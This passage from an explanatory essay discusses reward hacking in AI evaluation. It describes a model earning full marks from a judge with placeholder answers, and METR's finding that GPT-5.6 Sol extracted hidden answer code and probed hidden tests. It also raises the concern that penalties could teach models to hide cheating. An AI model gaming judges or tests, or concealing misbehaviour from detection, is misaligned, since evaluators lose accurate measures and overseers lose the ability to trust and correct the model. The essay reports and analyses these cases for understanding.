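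A judge that has the right answer can still reward an empty response if it fills in what the model left out. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model had to propose scientific ideas, and a judge compared them with the summary of a real paper. The model learned to write only a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge supplied the missing idea, found that it matched the summary and gave full marks. The average reward rose from almost zero to almost the maximum.

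Tests of programming ability can fail in a different way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

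| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range would be unstable even without cheating. Finding hidden tests takes skill, but not the skill METR wanted to measure. In signalling theory terms, a passed test is an honest signal only if cheating is impossible or leaves the cheat worse off.

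Punishing cheating that testers notice could also favour cheating they miss. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection.

Language models have probably gained in ability as well as display. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and newer models have scored higher. Much of this increase probably reflects real ability, because a trick that works on one benchmark is unlikely to raise scores on many different ones. But developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, so the increase does not show that competing for approval produced that ability.
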